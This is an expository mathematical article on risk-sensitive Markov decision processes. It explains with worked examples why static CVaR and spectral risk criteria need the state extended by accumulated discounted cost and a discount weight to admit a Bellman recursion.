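# State augmentation for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes: accumulated cost and discount weight as extra state variables

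## Why the risk of a total discounted cost has no Bellman equation in the original state

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts repeatedly under uncertainty. At each step the agent observes the state of a system, picks an action and incurs a cost, and the system then moves at random to a new state. MDPs are a standard tool in operations research and economics, and they underlie reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. In the usual problem the agent minimises the expected total cost. Richard Bellman developed the method for solving it in the 1950s, using an equation that expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may follow.

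The expected cost does not measure how widely the cost can vary. An insurer may prefer a somewhat higher average cost if that makes ruinous years rarer, so it can minimise a risk measure of the total cost instead of the mean. Bellman's equation then fails for most risk measures. State augmentation restores it by adding one or two numbers to the state, chiefly the cost accumulated so far. Much of the theory comes from Nicole Bäuerle and her co-authors Jonathan Ott, Ulrich Rieder and Alexander Glauner. Bäuerle and Ott's *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011) used this method to solve the problem for the average of the worst outcomes, which is now the most studied case.

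### Costs, histories and policies

Write x for the state and a for the action. In Bäuerle and Ott's model a single probability law, which depends only on the current state and action, draws the next state and the cost together. The cost can therefore be random even when the next state is certain. A discount factor β between 0 and 1 makes later costs count for less, and the quantity of interest is the total discounted cost

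C = C₀ + βC₁ + β²C₂ + …,

where the sum stops at a fixed horizon or, if β is below 1, runs on for ever.

The history at time n is the record of states, actions and costs up to that point, ending with the current state. A policy specifies what the agent does at each time. It is history-dependent if it may use the whole history, Markov if it uses only the current state and the time, and stationary if it is Markov and applies the same rule at every time. Each class contains the next. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) define the classes this way in *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes*. A policy may also randomise, which means that the agent picks its action at random with probabilities set by the policy.

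There are far more history-dependent policies than Markov policies. If ten outcomes are possible at each step, there are ten billion possible histories after ten steps, and a history-dependent policy needs an instruction for each of them, whereas a Markov policy needs only one for each state and time step.

### What the Bellman equation uses

For expected cost the small class is enough. Let Vₙ(x) be the lowest expected cost from time n onwards when the system is in state x, counted in the money of period n. After the last period nothing remains to pay, so the value there is zero (or a given terminal cost), and the earlier values follow backwards:

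Vₙ(x) = min over a of { c(x, a) + β · Σ p(y | x, a) · Vₙ₊₁(y) },

where c(x, a) is the expected immediate cost, p(y | x, a) is the probability of moving to y, and the sum runs over all next states y. The minimising actions form a deterministic Markov policy, and no history-dependent policy does better. Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2025), in *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation*, state the result for rewards, with a maximum in place of the minimum. Over an infinite horizon the time index disappears and V stands on both sides. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give conditions of continuity and compactness under which the equation has exactly one solution in a suitable class of functions, and a stationary policy is optimal.

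The recursion depends on two facts about expectations. Suppose n steps have passed and the agent has paid the discounted amount s so far. Let C′ be everything still to come, again in the money of period n. The total is C = s + βⁿC′, so

E[C | history] = s + βⁿ · E[C′ | history].

The past cost s is now fixed, so it adds the same amount whatever the agent does next. Since βⁿ is a positive factor, the ranking of the available actions depends only on E[C′]. The probabilities of future states and costs depend on the past only through the current state, so the best action does too.

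The other fact is linearity. Seen from the start,

E[C] = Σ P(h) · E[C | h],

where the sum runs over the histories h that can have occurred by time n. Earlier actions have already settled the weights P(h). If the agent lowers the expected cost after one history, the sum falls and no other term moves. Each branch is a problem of its own. Probabilists call this the tower property, and as Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, point out, it does not hold for most risk measures of a total.

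Bäuerle and colleagues recall the classical theorem that for every history-dependent policy there is a Markov policy, possibly randomised, under which state and action have the same joint distribution at each date. The two policies have the same expected total cost, because the expectation of a sum depends only on these date-by-date distributions. The distribution of the total cost also depends on whether high early costs tend to be followed by high or low later costs, and this can differ between the two policies.

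### Four ways to measure the risk of a cost

Throughout, X is a random cost and large values are bad. The Value-at-Risk at level α is a quantile, the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least α:

VaR_α(X) = inf { x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ α }.

It takes no account of how bad things get beyond that number. The Conditional Value-at-Risk, or CVaR, averages over the part beyond it. It is the mean of the worst 1 − α share of outcomes,

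CVaR_α(X) = 1/(1 − α) · ∫ VaR_u(X) du, with u running from α to 1.

Other authors call the same quantity Expected Shortfall or Average Value-at-Risk. As α falls to 0 it approaches the expectation, and as α rises to 1 it approaches the worst case. Many texts describe CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. That is right for continuous distributions and can go wrong otherwise. A cost of 3 or 7 with equal chance has a VaR of 3 at level 1/2. Conditioning on a cost of at least 3 excludes nothing and yields the overall mean, 5, whereas the worst half of the outcomes is plainly 7, and the integral gives 7. (Papers that maximise rewards often write α for the share of outcomes in the tail, so their α of 0.05 is a level of 0.95 here.)

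The entropic risk measure uses an exponential to make large costs weigh more:

ρ(X) = (1/γ) · ln E[exp(γX)], with γ > 0.

For small γ it is roughly the mean plus γ/2 times the variance, so γ measures risk aversion. Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced it into MDPs in 1972, and for a long time "risk-sensitive" referred only to this criterion.

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all the quantiles of the cost,

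ρ_φ(X) = ∫ VaR_u(X) · φ(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1,

where the weight φ is non-negative, never decreases in u and integrates to 1. Worse quantiles therefore never get less weight than better ones. CVaR is the special case in which φ is zero below α and constant above it, and every spectral risk measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels.

Applying any of these measures once to the total cost C gives a static criterion. A recursive (or nested) criterion applies the measure again at every step, which yields a Bellman equation directly. However, *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) observes that the resulting number need not measure the tail of the total cost.

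### An example with two costs

Even in a two-period problem, policies that depend only on the state can all be suboptimal under static CVaR. Let the discount factor be β = 1/2, so that the second cost is halved. The first cost is 0 or 4 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The system then enters the same state in both cases, and the agent chooses between a safe cost of 6 and a risky cost that is 0 or 10 with equal probability. After a first cost of 0, the discounted total is 3 with the safe choice and 0 or 5 with the risky one. After a first cost of 4, it is 7 with the safe choice and 4 or 9 with the risky one.

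There are four deterministic policies. The last two use the history, because they react to a first cost that the state does not record.

| Choice in the second period | Possible totals | CVaR at level 1/2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 3 or 7, each with probability 1/2 | 7 | 5 |
| Always risky | 0, 4, 5 or 9, each with probability 1/4 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Risky after 0, safe after 4 | 0 or 5, each with probability 1/4; 7 with probability 1/2 | 7 | 4.75 |
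| Safe after 0, risky after 4 | 3 with probability 1/2; 4 or 9, each with probability 1/4 | 6.5 | 4.75 |

The last policy is the best, but an agent who sees only the state cannot follow it, and randomising does not help. Suppose the agent takes the risky cost with probability p whatever the first cost was. The worst half of the outcomes then consists of 9 with probability p/4, 7 with probability (1 − p)/2 and 5 with probability p/4, and these probabilities add up to 1/2. The average of these outcomes is 2 · (9p/4 + 7(1 − p)/2 + 5p/4) = 7 for any p, so every state-only policy has a CVaR of 7.

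The best policy gambles after bad luck and plays safe after good luck because CVaR here averages only the worst half of outcomes, the tail. Under this policy, the tail is exactly the branch in which the first cost was 4. The agent in that branch should therefore care only about the mean total, which is lower for the risky choice, 6.5 against 7. After a first cost of 0, the safe choice gives a total of 3, which stays outside the tail and does not affect CVaR. The risky choice would give a total of 0 or 5 with equal probability. The 0 would not lower CVaR, but the 5 would replace the other branch's total of 4 in the tail and bring CVaR back up to 7.

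The example also shows that the matching theorem does not extend to CVaR. Under the best policy, the agent picks safe and risky with probability 1/2 each, as calculated before the first cost is known. A state-only agent can reproduce these probabilities by flipping a fair coin. Each period's cost then has the same distribution as under the best policy, and the mean total is still 4.75. However, the CVaR is 7 instead of 6.5, because the coin flip does not depend on the first cost.

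Backward calculation in the original state does no better. An agent who ranks the second-period options by their own CVaR compares 6 with 10 and chooses the safe option, while one who ranks them by their mean compares 6 with 5 and chooses the risky one. Neither agent's choice depends on the first cost, and the result is 7 in both cases.

### Which of the two facts fails

CVaR has no Bellman equation in the original state because it is not linear, so each branch cannot be solved by itself. The past cost alone causes no difficulty, since adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises CVaR by that amount and changes no ranking. Suppose that after a first cost of 4, the safe choice gives a total of 7 for certain and the risky choice has a CVaR of 9. Within this branch, the safe choice is better. But half the time the process takes the other branch, where the total is 3. When both branches are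 included, the overall CVaR is 7 for the safe choice and 6.5 for the risky one, so the risky choice is better.

If the agent minimises the expectation of a nonlinear function of the total cost, the criterion is still linear across branches, but past and future costs enter the function together. The effect of an extra unit of cost can therefore depend on how much cost has already accumulated. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear function, which breaks the step-by-step decomposition.

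Almost no criteria pass both tests. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) studied problems with a finite horizon and no discounting. They considered a backward algorithm that keeps as much information as possible, storing the entire distribution of the future total for each state, and picks the action whose distribution scores best. They proved that any criterion this algorithm always optimises must have two properties. Independence requires that mixing two distributions with a common third one never reverses their ranking, and translation requires that shifting both by the same constant never does so. These properties restate the two facts about expectations as conditions on rankings. Among criteria that are continuous in the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another), only the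 expectation and the exponential family behind entropic risk have both properties. The theorem does not cover quantiles, which are not continuous in this sense, but they fail the independence test directly.

Storing more information about the future than a single number per state does not make the original state sufficient, because the theorem applies even to an algorithm that stores all of it. In the example, an agent in the second period can know the exact distribution of every remaining cost and still not know whether to gamble.

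With discounting, even the exponential criterion is no longer an exception, at least for a rule that ignores the date. Past cost s still drops out, because exp(γ(s + βⁿC′)) = exp(γs) exp(γβⁿC′), but the remaining factor depends on n. The agent therefore behaves at time n as if its risk aversion were γβⁿ, so its criterion changes with the date. Take γ = 0.12, β = 1/2 and the earlier choice between a sure cost of 6 and an even chance of 0 or 10. If the cost comes at once, the entropic risks are 6 and about 6.42, and the agent chooses the sure cost. If it comes one period later, the discounted costs are a sure 3 and an even chance of 0 or 5, the risks are 3 and about 2.87, and the agent chooses the gamble. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) treats this dependence on time as an intrinsic feature of the discounted problem. Adding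 the date to the original state is enough here, whereas CVaR requires far more.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, note that for many criteria on the distribution of the total, no stationary Markov policy is optimal. This rules out the two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, value iteration and policy iteration, along with other methods built to output such a policy. Policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by small adjustments of its parameters, avoid the Bellman equation, but Muni and colleagues point out that most of those designed for CVaR search only among Markov policies. In the example above, such a method could not improve on 7.

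### A best policy with a bad continuation

Bäuerle and Ott show another side of the failure with a three-state example. In state 1 the agent has two actions. Action 1 costs nothing and leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. Action 2 costs 0.5 and leads to state 3. States 2 and 3 are absorbing and offer no choice of action; state 2 costs 1 per period and state 3 costs nothing. The level (τ in their notation) is 1/2, and β = 0.4. The agent starts in state 1 and incurs two costs.

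They consider policies that depend only on the current state and the date, of which there are three:

- Action 1, then action 1 again if the system is still in state 1. The total is 0 or 0.4 with equal chance, and the CVaR is 0.4.
- Action 1, then action 2 if the system is still in state 1. The total is 0.2 or 0.4 with equal chance, and the CVaR is again 0.4.
- Action 2 at once. The total is 0.5 for certain, and so is the CVaR.

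The first two policies tie for best. If the system is still in state 1 after one period, with one cost left to incur, the first policy continues at a cost of 0 and the second at a cost of 0.5. So the second policy is optimal at the start, but its continuation is not optimal one period later.

This could not happen with expected cost, because waste in any state reached with positive probability raises the mean. Here the wasted 0.5, or 0.2 after discounting, falls in the better half of the outcomes and does not change the CVaR. Bäuerle and Ott conclude that the principle of optimality, by which every continuation of an optimal policy is itself optimal, fails for CVaR among these policies, and that the criterion is not time-consistent (a plan that is optimal at the start need not be optimal when the agent solves the problem again later). Their example is a mild case, though, because a backward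 calculation with CVaR would pick action 1 in both periods and so still find an optimal policy. In the two-cost example, the same calculation picks the safe cost every time and misses the optimum by 0.5.

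## Writing the objective as the expectation of a function of the total cost

The expectation of a function g of the total cost C is linear across branches, unlike CVaR, so an agent that minimises E[g(C)] can solve each branch separately if it knows how much cost has already accumulated there. The method therefore starts by expressing the risk measure through such expectations. Some objectives already have this form, but for CVaR and its relatives the agent must choose one extra number, or a whole function, along with the policy.

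### Disutility functions and certainty equivalents

In the easy case, the agent already has a disutility function, an increasing function g that measures how bad a total cost is. If g is convex, each further unit of cost adds at least as much disutility as the one before, and the agent is risk-averse. The values of g have no natural unit, so one often reports the certainty equivalent g⁻¹(E[g(C)]) instead, which is the sure cost that the agent finds as bad as the random cost C. When g is strictly increasing, a policy that minimises the expected disutility also minimises the certainty equivalent. Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, solved this problem for total and discounted costs by extending the state.

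With g(x) = exp(γx), the certainty equivalent is the entropic risk measure. Most other choices of g give certainty equivalents that are awkward as measures of risk, because adding a sure cost does not raise them by exactly that amount. If g(x) = x² and the cost is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the certainty equivalent is √50, about 7.07. Adding a sure cost of 10 makes the total 10 or 20 and the certainty equivalent √250, about 15.81, an increase of only 8.74. Bäuerle and Glauner cite a 2007 theorem by Müller showing that only the plain expectation and the exponential give a certainty equivalent that rises by exactly the amount of any sure cost. This affects how one interprets the certainty equivalent, but the optimisation works for other functions too.

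### CVaR as a minimum over thresholds

No single g ranks all random costs the way CVaR does. In 2000, however, Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that CVaR is the smallest member of a family of expectations:

CVaR_α(X) = min over q of { q + E[(X − q)⁺] / (1 − α) },

where (y)⁺ is y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. For a given threshold q, only the cost above q counts, and it counts 1/(1 − α) times.

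Raising q by a small amount ε increases the first term by ε and reduces the second by about ε · P(X > q)/(1 − α). For a continuous distribution, the two changes cancel when P(X > q) = 1 − α, which happens when q is the Value-at-Risk. (If the distribution has jumps, they may cancel along a whole interval or nowhere, but the Value-at-Risk is still a minimiser.) At this q, the second term is the average excess over q in the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. Adding q gives the average of those outcomes, so the minimum is CVaR.

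In the two-cost example, the best policy produced a total cost of 3 with probability 1/2, and 4 or 9 with probability 1/4 each. At level 1/2 and q = 3, the expression is 3 + 2 · (1/4 + 6/4) = 6.5, the CVaR found earlier. It is also 6.5 at q = 4 and rises to 7 at q = 5.

The agent wants the policy π whose total cost C_π has the lowest CVaR, so it now faces two minimisations, and it can swap them:

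inf over π of CVaR_α(C_π) = inf over q of { q + [inf over π of E[(C_π − q)⁺]] / (1 − α) }.

The minimisations over policies and over the threshold q can always be swapped, because either order gives the lowest value over all pairs of a policy and a threshold. The inner problem minimises E[(C_π − q)⁺] over policies with q held fixed, and the outer problem then finds the best q. Bäuerle and Glauner trace this two-step approach for CVaR to Bäuerle and Ott.

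The inner problem does split by branch. Take q = 4 in the two-cost example.

- After a first cost of 0, the safe choice gives a total of 3 and no excess over 4. The risky choice gives 0 or 5, with an expected excess of 0.5. The agent plays safe.
- After a first cost of 4, the safe choice gives 7, an excess of 3. The risky choice gives 4 or 9, with an expected excess of 2.5. The agent gambles.

Each comparison uses only its own branch, and together they produce the policy that no state-only agent could follow. Its value is 4 + 2 · (0 + 2.5)/2 = 6.5. The agent needs to know its first cost and have a good threshold. With q = 6, it would play safe after a first cost of 4, since an excess of 1 is better than an expected excess of 1.5, and the expression would equal 7.

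### Optimized certainty equivalents

The CVaR formula belongs to a family that Ben-Tal and Teboulle named optimized certainty equivalents, or OCEs. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give the version for costs:

OCE(X) = inf over η of { η + E[ℓ(X − η)] }.

Here ℓ is convex and nondecreasing, with ℓ(0) = 0 and a slope of at most 1 just below zero and at least 1 just above. One can think of η as a reserve that the agent sets aside in advance. Then g(x) = η + ℓ(x − η) is the reserve plus at least 1 for each unit by which the total cost x exceeds it, or minus at most 1 for each unused unit. The OCE is the expectation of g under the best choice of η. For each fixed η, the agent minimises this expectation, and the same swap applies.

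Choosing ℓ(y) = (y)⁺/(1 − α) gives CVaR, with the reserve as the threshold. Choosing ℓ(y) = (exp(γy) − 1)/γ gives entropic risk: setting the derivative with respect to η to zero shows that the best reserve is the entropic risk itself, and the other term vanishes. (The outer search is superfluous there, since the agent can minimise E[exp(γC)] directly.)

The family also covers the mean plus half the variance, but only for a cost that never falls more than 1 below its mean. The function is ℓ(y) = y + y²/2 for y above −1, and ℓ(y) = −1/2 below that. It is constant below −1 because ℓ must be nondecreasing, and y + y²/2 is decreasing on that range.

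### Spectral risk and the convex conjugate

A spectral risk measure mixes CVaRs at many levels, and each level has its own threshold. One number no longer suffices, and a whole function takes its place. Bäuerle and Glauner use a formula that Pichler proved for integrable costs. For non-negative costs and a bounded weight function φ,

ρ_φ(X) = inf over g of { E[g(X)] + ∫ g*(φ(u)) du }, with u running from 0 to 1,

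where g ranges over all increasing convex functions. The function g* is the convex conjugate of g,

g*(y) = sup over x of { xy − g(x) }.

Geometrically, if you raise a line of slope y until it touches the graph of g from below, it crosses the vertical axis at height −g*(y). The integral stops the agent from choosing a very low g. Subtracting a constant k from g lowers the expectation by k and raises the integral by k, so their sum stays the same. The integral depends on g and φ but not on X, so it is constant once the agent has chosen g and doesn't affect the inner problem.

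The proof starts from the inequality g(x) + g*(y) ≥ xy, which holds for all x and y by the definition of the conjugate. Let U be the rank of the cost X within its distribution, a number uniform between 0 and 1 such that X equals the U-quantile of that distribution. Setting x = X and y = φ(U) and taking expectations turns the left side into the expression in braces and the right side into E[X · φ(U)], which is ρ_φ(X). The expression is therefore at least the spectral risk for every g.

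Equality holds when φ(U) is the slope of g at X. If F is the distribution function of the cost, the best g therefore has slope

g′(x) = φ(F(x)).

In words, the harm done by one more unit of cost at level x equals the weight that the risk measure puts on the rank of x. Bäuerle and Glauner also write this g as a mixture of CVaR functions,

g(x) = ∫ { q_α + (x − q_α)⁺/(1 − α) } μ(dα),

where q_α is the Value-at-Risk at level α and μ contains the weights with which ρ_φ mixes the CVaRs.

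Suppose an agent minimises the average of the mean and the CVaR at level 1/2. The weight φ is then 1/2 on the lower half of the ranks and 3/2 on the upper half. For the totals 3, 4 and 9 of the best policy above, one optimal function is g(x) = x/2 + 3/2 + (x − 3)⁺, which has slope 1/2 up to 3 and slope 3/2 beyond. The conjugate of g is −3/2 at slope 1/2 and 3/2 at slope 3/2, so the integral is zero. E[g(C)] is 5.625, halfway between the mean of 4.75 and the CVaR of 6.5.

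The best g depends on the distribution of the total cost, which depends on the policy, and the agent finds the policy by using g. Because of this circularity, g has to remain a variable of the outer problem, which is now a search over functions.

The formula also covers an agent that first applies a disutility function to the total cost and then measures the spectral risk of the result. Bäuerle and Glauner point out that the inner problem keeps its form, with g applied to the disutility of the total cost.

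### When the extra choice is a maximum

Many risk measures also have a formula with a supremum. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz recall one for the OCE. In terms of costs, it is the highest value, over alternative probability laws, of the expected cost minus a penalty for the law's distance from the true one. This is a natural way to think about caution, but it does not help split the problem, because the agent would have to minimise over policies a quantity that an imaginary opponent maximises. Solving for the policy first, separately for each choice of the opponent, gives a value that is never too high but can be too low.

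A risk-seeking agent runs into this gap. Suppose it minimises the average of the best half of outcomes, which is

max over q of { q − 2 · E[(q − X)⁺] }.

The agent can accept a sure cost of 1, or a gamble that costs 0 with probability 1/4 and 2 otherwise. The best half of the gamble consists of 0 and 2 in equal parts, which average 1, so both options score 1. If the agent swaps the order, minimising over the two options for each q and then maximising over q, it gets 2/3 at q = 4/3, which is not the score of either option.

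Ávila Pires and colleagues make this swap for the mirror-image problem with rewards. They have in mind search problems, such as the discovery of algorithms, where one excellent result is worth a lot and poor ones can be discarded. The swap depends on allowing policies to randomise. An agent that takes the gamble with probability 2/3 has costs of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so its best half averages exactly 2/3. But solving the inner problem at q = 4/3 does not by itself give this probability. Both options tie there, and an agent that always takes the same one still has a best-half average of 1.

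Coin tosses also provide a quick test of whether an infimum formula can exist. If a coin, fair or not, decides between two random costs, an expression of the form E[g(X)] plus a constant equals the average of its values for the two costs, weighted by the coin's probabilities. An infimum over such expressions therefore cannot fall below the weighted average of the two separate infima. In the example, a coin toss between two options that each score 1 produced a score of 2/3, so no infimum formula exists for this criterion. An agent with a concave disutility function is also risk-seeking, but its objective is already an expectation, so risk-seeking alone does not rule out such a formula.

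### Variance, quantiles and other distortions

The mean plus λ times the variance passes the test. The variance is the smallest expected squared distance to a fixed number b, so

E[X] + λ · Var(X) = min over b of E[X + λ(X − b)²].

The swap works as before, but g(x) = x + λ(x − b)² is not increasing. Up to a constant, it is λ times the squared distance to the target b − 1/(2λ), so it penalises costs both below and above the target. An agent minimising this objective can therefore benefit from wasting money. Let λ = 1 and let the cost be 0 or 4 with equal probability, so that the criterion, mean plus variance, is 2 + 4 = 6. If the agent adds 3 to the cost whenever it would have been 0, the cost is 3 or 4 and the criterion drops to 3.5 + 0.25 = 3.75. Results that assume an increasing g, such as those of Bäuerle and Glauner, do not cover this objective. For a finite horizon, Ávila Pires and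 colleagues show that dynamic programming with an added variable for past rewards minimises the expected squared distance to a target.

For quantiles it helps to look at a larger class. A distortion risk measure averages the quantiles with weights from an increasing function ψ that runs from 0 to 1, and for non-negative costs it equals

ρ(X) = ∫ [1 − ψ(F(x))] dx, with x running from 0 to infinity.

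Spectral risk measures are the distortion risk measures with a continuous convex ψ. Choosing between two costs by a coin toss averages their distribution functions F, so the criterion passes the coin test exactly when ψ is convex. No infimum formula exists for any other distortion, such as one that overweights both the best and the worst outcomes.

The Value-at-Risk is among those that fail, because its ψ jumps from 0 to 1 at α. But it is at most q exactly when P(X > q) is at most 1 − α, so the agent can find the policy that minimises P(X > q) for a fixed q, then look for the smallest q at which this minimum is at most 1 − α. For each q, the objective is again the expectation of g(X), with g equal to 1 above q and 0 otherwise.

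In the two-cost example, the lowest possible Value-at-Risk at level 3/4 is 4, compared with 7 for always playing safe and 5 for always gambling. No policy brings the probability of exceeding 3 below 1/2, but the policy that plays safe after a cost of 0 and gambles after a cost of 4 brings the probability of exceeding 4 down to 1/4. For MDPs with finitely many states and actions, Bäuerle and Glauner refer to an algorithm for minimising quantiles that Li and co-authors published in 2017.

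### What dynamic programming can optimise directly

Ávila Pires and colleagues start from the algorithm, a dynamic programme that stores the whole distribution of the future total. Its state includes the stock, a single variable that holds past rewards rescaled to the present period. They ask which criteria such a programme can optimise without rewriting, and find two conditions.

Indifference to mixtures requires that if plan A scores at least as well as plan B from every combination of state and stock, it still does when the starting combination is chosen at random. Indifference to scaling requires that if one random total scores at least as well as another, it still does after both are multiplied by the discount factor.

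With a finite horizon, the two conditions together guarantee that value iteration and policy iteration reach the optimum. Both are also necessary. For any criterion that violates one of them, Ávila Pires and colleagues construct an MDP in which an agent that knows the optimal distributions exactly, and at every step picks an action that looks best by the criterion, still ends up with a suboptimal policy. In the construction for the scaling condition, the agent waits one period at no cost and then chooses between two gambles whose ranking flips under discounting. Without discounting, the scaling condition holds trivially, so the guarantee depends only on indifference to mixtures.

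Every expected disutility is indifferent to mixtures. It is indifferent to scaling only if multiplying the total by β multiplies g(x) − g(0) by a constant factor. This is true of x², |x| and (x)⁺ but not of the exponential. Dynamic programming with stock can therefore minimise any expected disutility in the undiscounted case with a finite horizon. Marthe and colleagues found that without the stock, it can minimise only the linear and exponential ones.

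CVaR is not indifferent to mixtures. In the two-cost example, playing safe is better after either first cost, but not overall. Closeness to a desired distribution is not indifferent to mixtures either. Suppose the agent wants its total cost to be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and measures the Wasserstein distance to that target. A sure 0 and a sure 1 are both at distance 1/2, so indifference to mixtures would require that replacing 0 by 1 in one of two equally likely branches leaves the distance unchanged. But the replacement turns a constant 0 into the target distribution, which reduces the distance to zero.

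Ávila Pires and colleagues can still optimise CVaR because they first apply the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The algorithm then works on the function (x)⁺, which meets both conditions, and the threshold enters through the starting value of the stock.

Their conditions allow slightly more than expected disutilities. For example, an agent may accept a policy only if the total cost is certain to stay within a budget, and regard all other policies as equally bad. This preference satisfies indifference to mixtures, but no function g represents it. Requiring the criterion to be Lipschitz as well, meaning that it changes at most in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between distributions, rules out such cases. Ávila Pires and colleagues need the Lipschitz property for their infinite-horizon guarantee, and they prove that only expected disutilities are both Lipschitz and indifferent to mixtures.

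### Recursive risk is a different objective

An agent can avoid the rewriting altogether if it is willing to change what it minimises. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, replace the expectation in the Bellman equation by a risk measure ρ. The value after the last period is the terminal cost, and before that

Vₙ = ρ(cost in period n + Vₙ₊₁),

where ρ uses the probabilities given the history so far. Under suitable continuity and compactness conditions a Markov policy is optimal, so the original state suffices. Researchers also use this type of criterion in learning: *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) takes the recursive OCE as the objective for reinforcement learning.

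The agent then minimises a quantity that can be far from the risk of the total. Consider two independent costs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, without discounting. The total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The worst half of the outcomes consists of 2 and 1 in equal parts, so the static CVaR at level 1/2 is 1.5. The nested calculation starts with the second cost, whose CVaR is 1 whatever the first cost was. Adding the first cost gives 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the nested CVaR is 2.

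The nested value equals the worst possible total. With ten such costs, the nested value would be 10, a total that occurs with probability 1 in 1,024, while the static CVaR would be about 6.23. The two criteria can also lead to different choices. If an agent could replace the two random costs with a sure total of 1.75, it would decline under the static criterion and accept under the nested one.

This contradicts a remark in the 2023 survey by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz. They define the recursive and the static problem for the whole OCE family, which includes CVaR, and then call the two equivalent when β = 1. Their reasons are that adding a constant to the outcome shifts the OCE by that constant, and that the OCE of a constant is the constant itself. These properties let the agent move a known cost into or out of the risk measure, but merging two nested measures into one requires the tower property,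 which they do not imply. In the example, the CVaR of the total is 1 given a first cost of 0, and 2 given a first cost of 1. The CVaR of those two numbers is 2, but the unconditional CVaR of the total is 1.5. The equivalence does hold for entropic risk, because the logarithm of the inner measure cancels the exponential of the outer one.

With discounting, the static and recursive problems, as the survey defines them, differ even for entropic risk, because the recursion measures the risk of a future cost before discounting it. In the earlier choice between a sure cost of 6 and an even chance of 0 or 10, one period ahead, the static criterion favoured the gamble. The undiscounted risk is 6 for the sure cost and 6.42 for the gamble. The recursive criterion halves these to 3 and 3.21, so the agent takes the sure cost.

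## Adding accumulated cost and discount weight to the state

To solve the inner problem for a fixed function g, the agent generally needs to know the cost accumulated so far and the factor that discounts the next cost, neither of which the original state records. Bäuerle and Glauner add both to the state, which gives an ordinary MDP that the agent can solve backwards from a finite horizon N.

### The extended state

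The extended state is a triple (x, s, t). Here x is the original state. The accumulated cost s is the discounted cost incurred so far, counted from time 0, and the discount weight t is the factor by which the next cost will be multiplied. If the system moves to x′ at a cost of c, the triple changes by the rule

(x, s, t) → (x′, s + t·c, β·t).

The process starts at (x₀, 0, 1) because no cost has accumulated and the first cost is undiscounted. After n steps, the discount weight t equals βⁿ. For example, if β = 1/2 and the first two costs are 4 and 6, the triple goes from (x₀, 0, 1) to (x₁, 4, 1/2) and then to (x₂, 7, 1/4).

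The available actions still depend only on x, and the probabilities of x′ and c only on x and the action. But the agent now pays at a different time. The new problem has no running cost, and at the end the agent pays

g(s + t·c_N(x)),

where c_N(x) is the terminal cost of the original problem, which may be zero. The argument of g is then the total discounted cost C, so the expected payment is E[g(C)]. The new problem needs no discount factor of its own, because t already does the discounting. (One can also spread the payment over time by charging g(s + t·c) − g(s) at each step. These charges add up to g(C) − g(0), provided the terminal cost is charged in the same way.)

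The extension gives the agent no information that it lacked before. It can compute s from the costs it has paid and t from the date, so a rule that maps (x, s, t) to an action is a particular kind of history-dependent policy for the original problem:

action at time n = dₙ(xₙ, c₀ + βc₁ + … + βⁿ⁻¹cₙ₋₁, βⁿ).

How much shorter such a rule is than a rule for every history depends on the discount factor β. Suppose each cost is a whole number from 0 to 9, so that ten steps allow ten billion cost histories. Without discounting, the accumulated cost s takes only 91 different values, and with β = 1/2 it takes 9,208. With β = 0.9, every cost history has a different discounted sum, so s takes ten billion values. Tracking s still helps in that case, because its values lie on a line. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* proves that for bounded costs the lowest achievable value of the inner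 problem is continuous and increasing in s and t. This lowest value is therefore similar for nearby values of s, so the agent can work with a grid of s values, which a list of histories alone would not allow.

### Deriving the recursion

Let Rₙ be the cost from period n onwards in the money of period n, including the terminal cost. It consists of the cost cₙ of that period and the discounted rest, Rₙ = cₙ + βRₙ₊₁. At every date,

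sₙ + tₙRₙ = C.

As time passes, cost moves from the second term to the first, but their sum is always the total cost. The agent can therefore apply g to the same random quantity at every date.

Now fix a policy π. Its value after a history hₙ is the conditional expectation

V_π(hₙ) = E[ g(sₙ + tₙRₙ) | hₙ ].

Splitting off the cost of period n turns the right side into

E[ g(sₙ + tₙcₙ + βtₙRₙ₊₁) | hₙ ].

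The first two terms inside g are the new accumulated cost, and βtₙ is the new discount weight, so this equals

E[ g(sₙ₊₁ + tₙ₊₁Rₙ₊₁) | hₙ ].

By the tower property, one can take this expectation in two stages, first over everything that may follow each longer history hₙ₊₁ and then over the longer histories themselves:

E[ E[ g(sₙ₊₁ + tₙ₊₁Rₙ₊₁) | hₙ₊₁ ] | hₙ ].

The inner expectation is the value of the policy one period later. Hence

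V_π(hₙ) = E[ V_π(hₙ₊₁) | hₙ ].

The tower property holds for the expectation of any random variable, including g(C), so this recursion over whole histories is valid without the extra variables. Adding them makes the recursion manageable because it can then use the triple in place of the whole history. At the end, the value is g(s_N + t_N·c_N(x_N)), a function of the triple alone. One period earlier, the triple and the action determine the probabilities of the next triple, so if the policy also chooses its action from the triple, the value is again a function of the triple alone. The same argument applies to each earlier period, back to time 0.

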